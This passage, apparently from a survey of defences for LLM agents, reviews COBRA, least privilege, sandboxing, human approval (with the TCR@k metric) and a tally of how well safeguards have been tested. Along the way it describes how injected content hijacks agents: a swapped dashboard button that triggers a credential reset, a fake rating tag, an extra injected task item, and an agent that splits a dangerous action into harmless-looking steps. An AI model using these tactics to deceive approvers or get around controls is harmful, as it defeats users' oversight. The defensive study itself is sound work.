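Their remedy, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent sees anything. Software enforces them on the requests that leave the computer, where a payment and a preview look different even if the clicks were the same. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the team's own benchmark and kept 97% of the utility on harmless tasks. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted,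 87.4% of the attacks succeeded.

COBRA blocks more attacks when it has a description of a site's operations. With one, it blocked all 19 of the WASP attacks that sent an unauthorised request. Without one, it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, and 14 of the 19 succeeded because they misused the site the user had sent the agent to. COBRA would also need a description to stop the swapped-button attack on the security dashboard, because the credential reset goes to the same site as the intended acknowledgement of the alert.

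The limits also come from a language model. In a check of 30 cases, the limits correctly separated authorised from unauthorised operations in 28. One of the two errors let an unauthorised operation through.

COBRA cannot reliably enforce a spending limit when a checkout request contains only product numbers. The software cannot read the total from such a request, so the agent has to take the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review may show a different figure. Zingrillo and colleagues have the planner ask the user when a critical value has no trusted source, such as a delivery address that the request doesn't give. The planner asked in 20 of 22 such cases. Asking protects the address but adds to the user's work.

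The drop in completed tasks is clearest when the same model runs with and without the design. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

PIPES checks whether a source may make a claim, which these planners do not. It could remove the 4.9 tag before a quarantined model used it as a value. A planner like CaMeL's could stop a command that PIPES had missed. Combining them seems sensible, although the tasks lost to each might add up.

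### Least privilege and sandboxing

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies this principle by creating a separate agent for each task. A filter passes on only the personal data the task needs, and the user must authorise anything beyond that. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives two agents different access tokens. The agent that handles trusted data can reach the user's private files, while the one that reads untrusted data gets a minimal set of tools.

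Existing products can fall well short of this. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examines agents that users extend with plug-ins. Each plug-in inherits all of the agent's access when it loads, even if it only works with one configuration file.

A sandbox isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer, and often from most of the network. *Agents of Chaos* points out that sandboxes and approval steps limit the damage malicious content can do once it is in the agent's context, but don't stop it from getting there.

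Limits on an agent's actions are useful against both kinds of hijacking. An agent without access to a user's bank account cannot empty it, whether an attacker gave the agent a command or a false invoice. But the limits must still allow the agent to do its task, so a sandbox cannot stop an agent that is allowed to order noodles from ordering the wrong ones.

### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking a consequential step. In the programming tool Visual Studio Code, for example, the assistant GitHub Copilot can read files freely but needs approval for other tool calls. When requests are frequent, people can develop confirmation fatigue and approve them without reading them.

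Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent can do for a given number of interruptions. Their metric, $\mathrm{TCR@}k$, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without an interruption. Fides completed 50.1%, because it asks only when an action breaks a policy. Prudentia, a version of Fides in which the agent knows the policies and plans around them, completed 59.1%. By this measure, strict policies make an agent more independent than one that always asks, although they had looked like a pure loss when compared with an undefended agent that never asks.

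Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten things to do, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine interruptions but makes the remaining approval riskier, because a user who overlooks an injected eleventh item approves that as well.

Approval works only if the user knows what they are approving, and they learn this from an agent that an attacker may have misled. An agent misled by the 4.9 tag might ask whether to order from the highest-rated restaurant, and the user would have no reason to refuse. *Agents of Chaos* adds that an agent can give a misleading reason for an action, or split a dangerous action into several steps that each look harmless.

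The confirmation message therefore needs information that did not pass through the agent's reasoning. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where each piece of data came from and whether the system trusts it, since an attacker cannot alter those labels. They have not yet designed or tested such a display. For the noodle order, the platform's own record of the restaurant's name, price and rating would expose the lie. The free-text option in content masking needs the same care, because it is secure only if the user refuses to approve malicious text.

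### How many safeguards have been tested

*Agents of Chaos* collected 452 safeguards from the literature up to July 2026. Of these, 247 try to prevent an attack and 141 try to detect one. Only 48 (10.6%) contain the damage, for example through least privilege, sandboxes or human approval.

The researchers then recorded every case in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. They found 660 such links, but the safeguard had been directly assessed against the attack in only 278 of them (42.1%). Protection was strong in 32 of the assessed cases (about 5% of all links), partial in 107 and limited in 139.

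The safeguards may still be effective on the other 382 links, which are untested. Some judgements in the data are also uncertain. Working independently, the two coders agreed on what a safeguard directly protects in only 40.9% of the cases they could compare, and they settled the rest by going back to the sources. The paper gives no agreement figure for the ratings of strong, partial and limited. But so many links are untested that the gap would remain even if the coders disagreed on many ratings.
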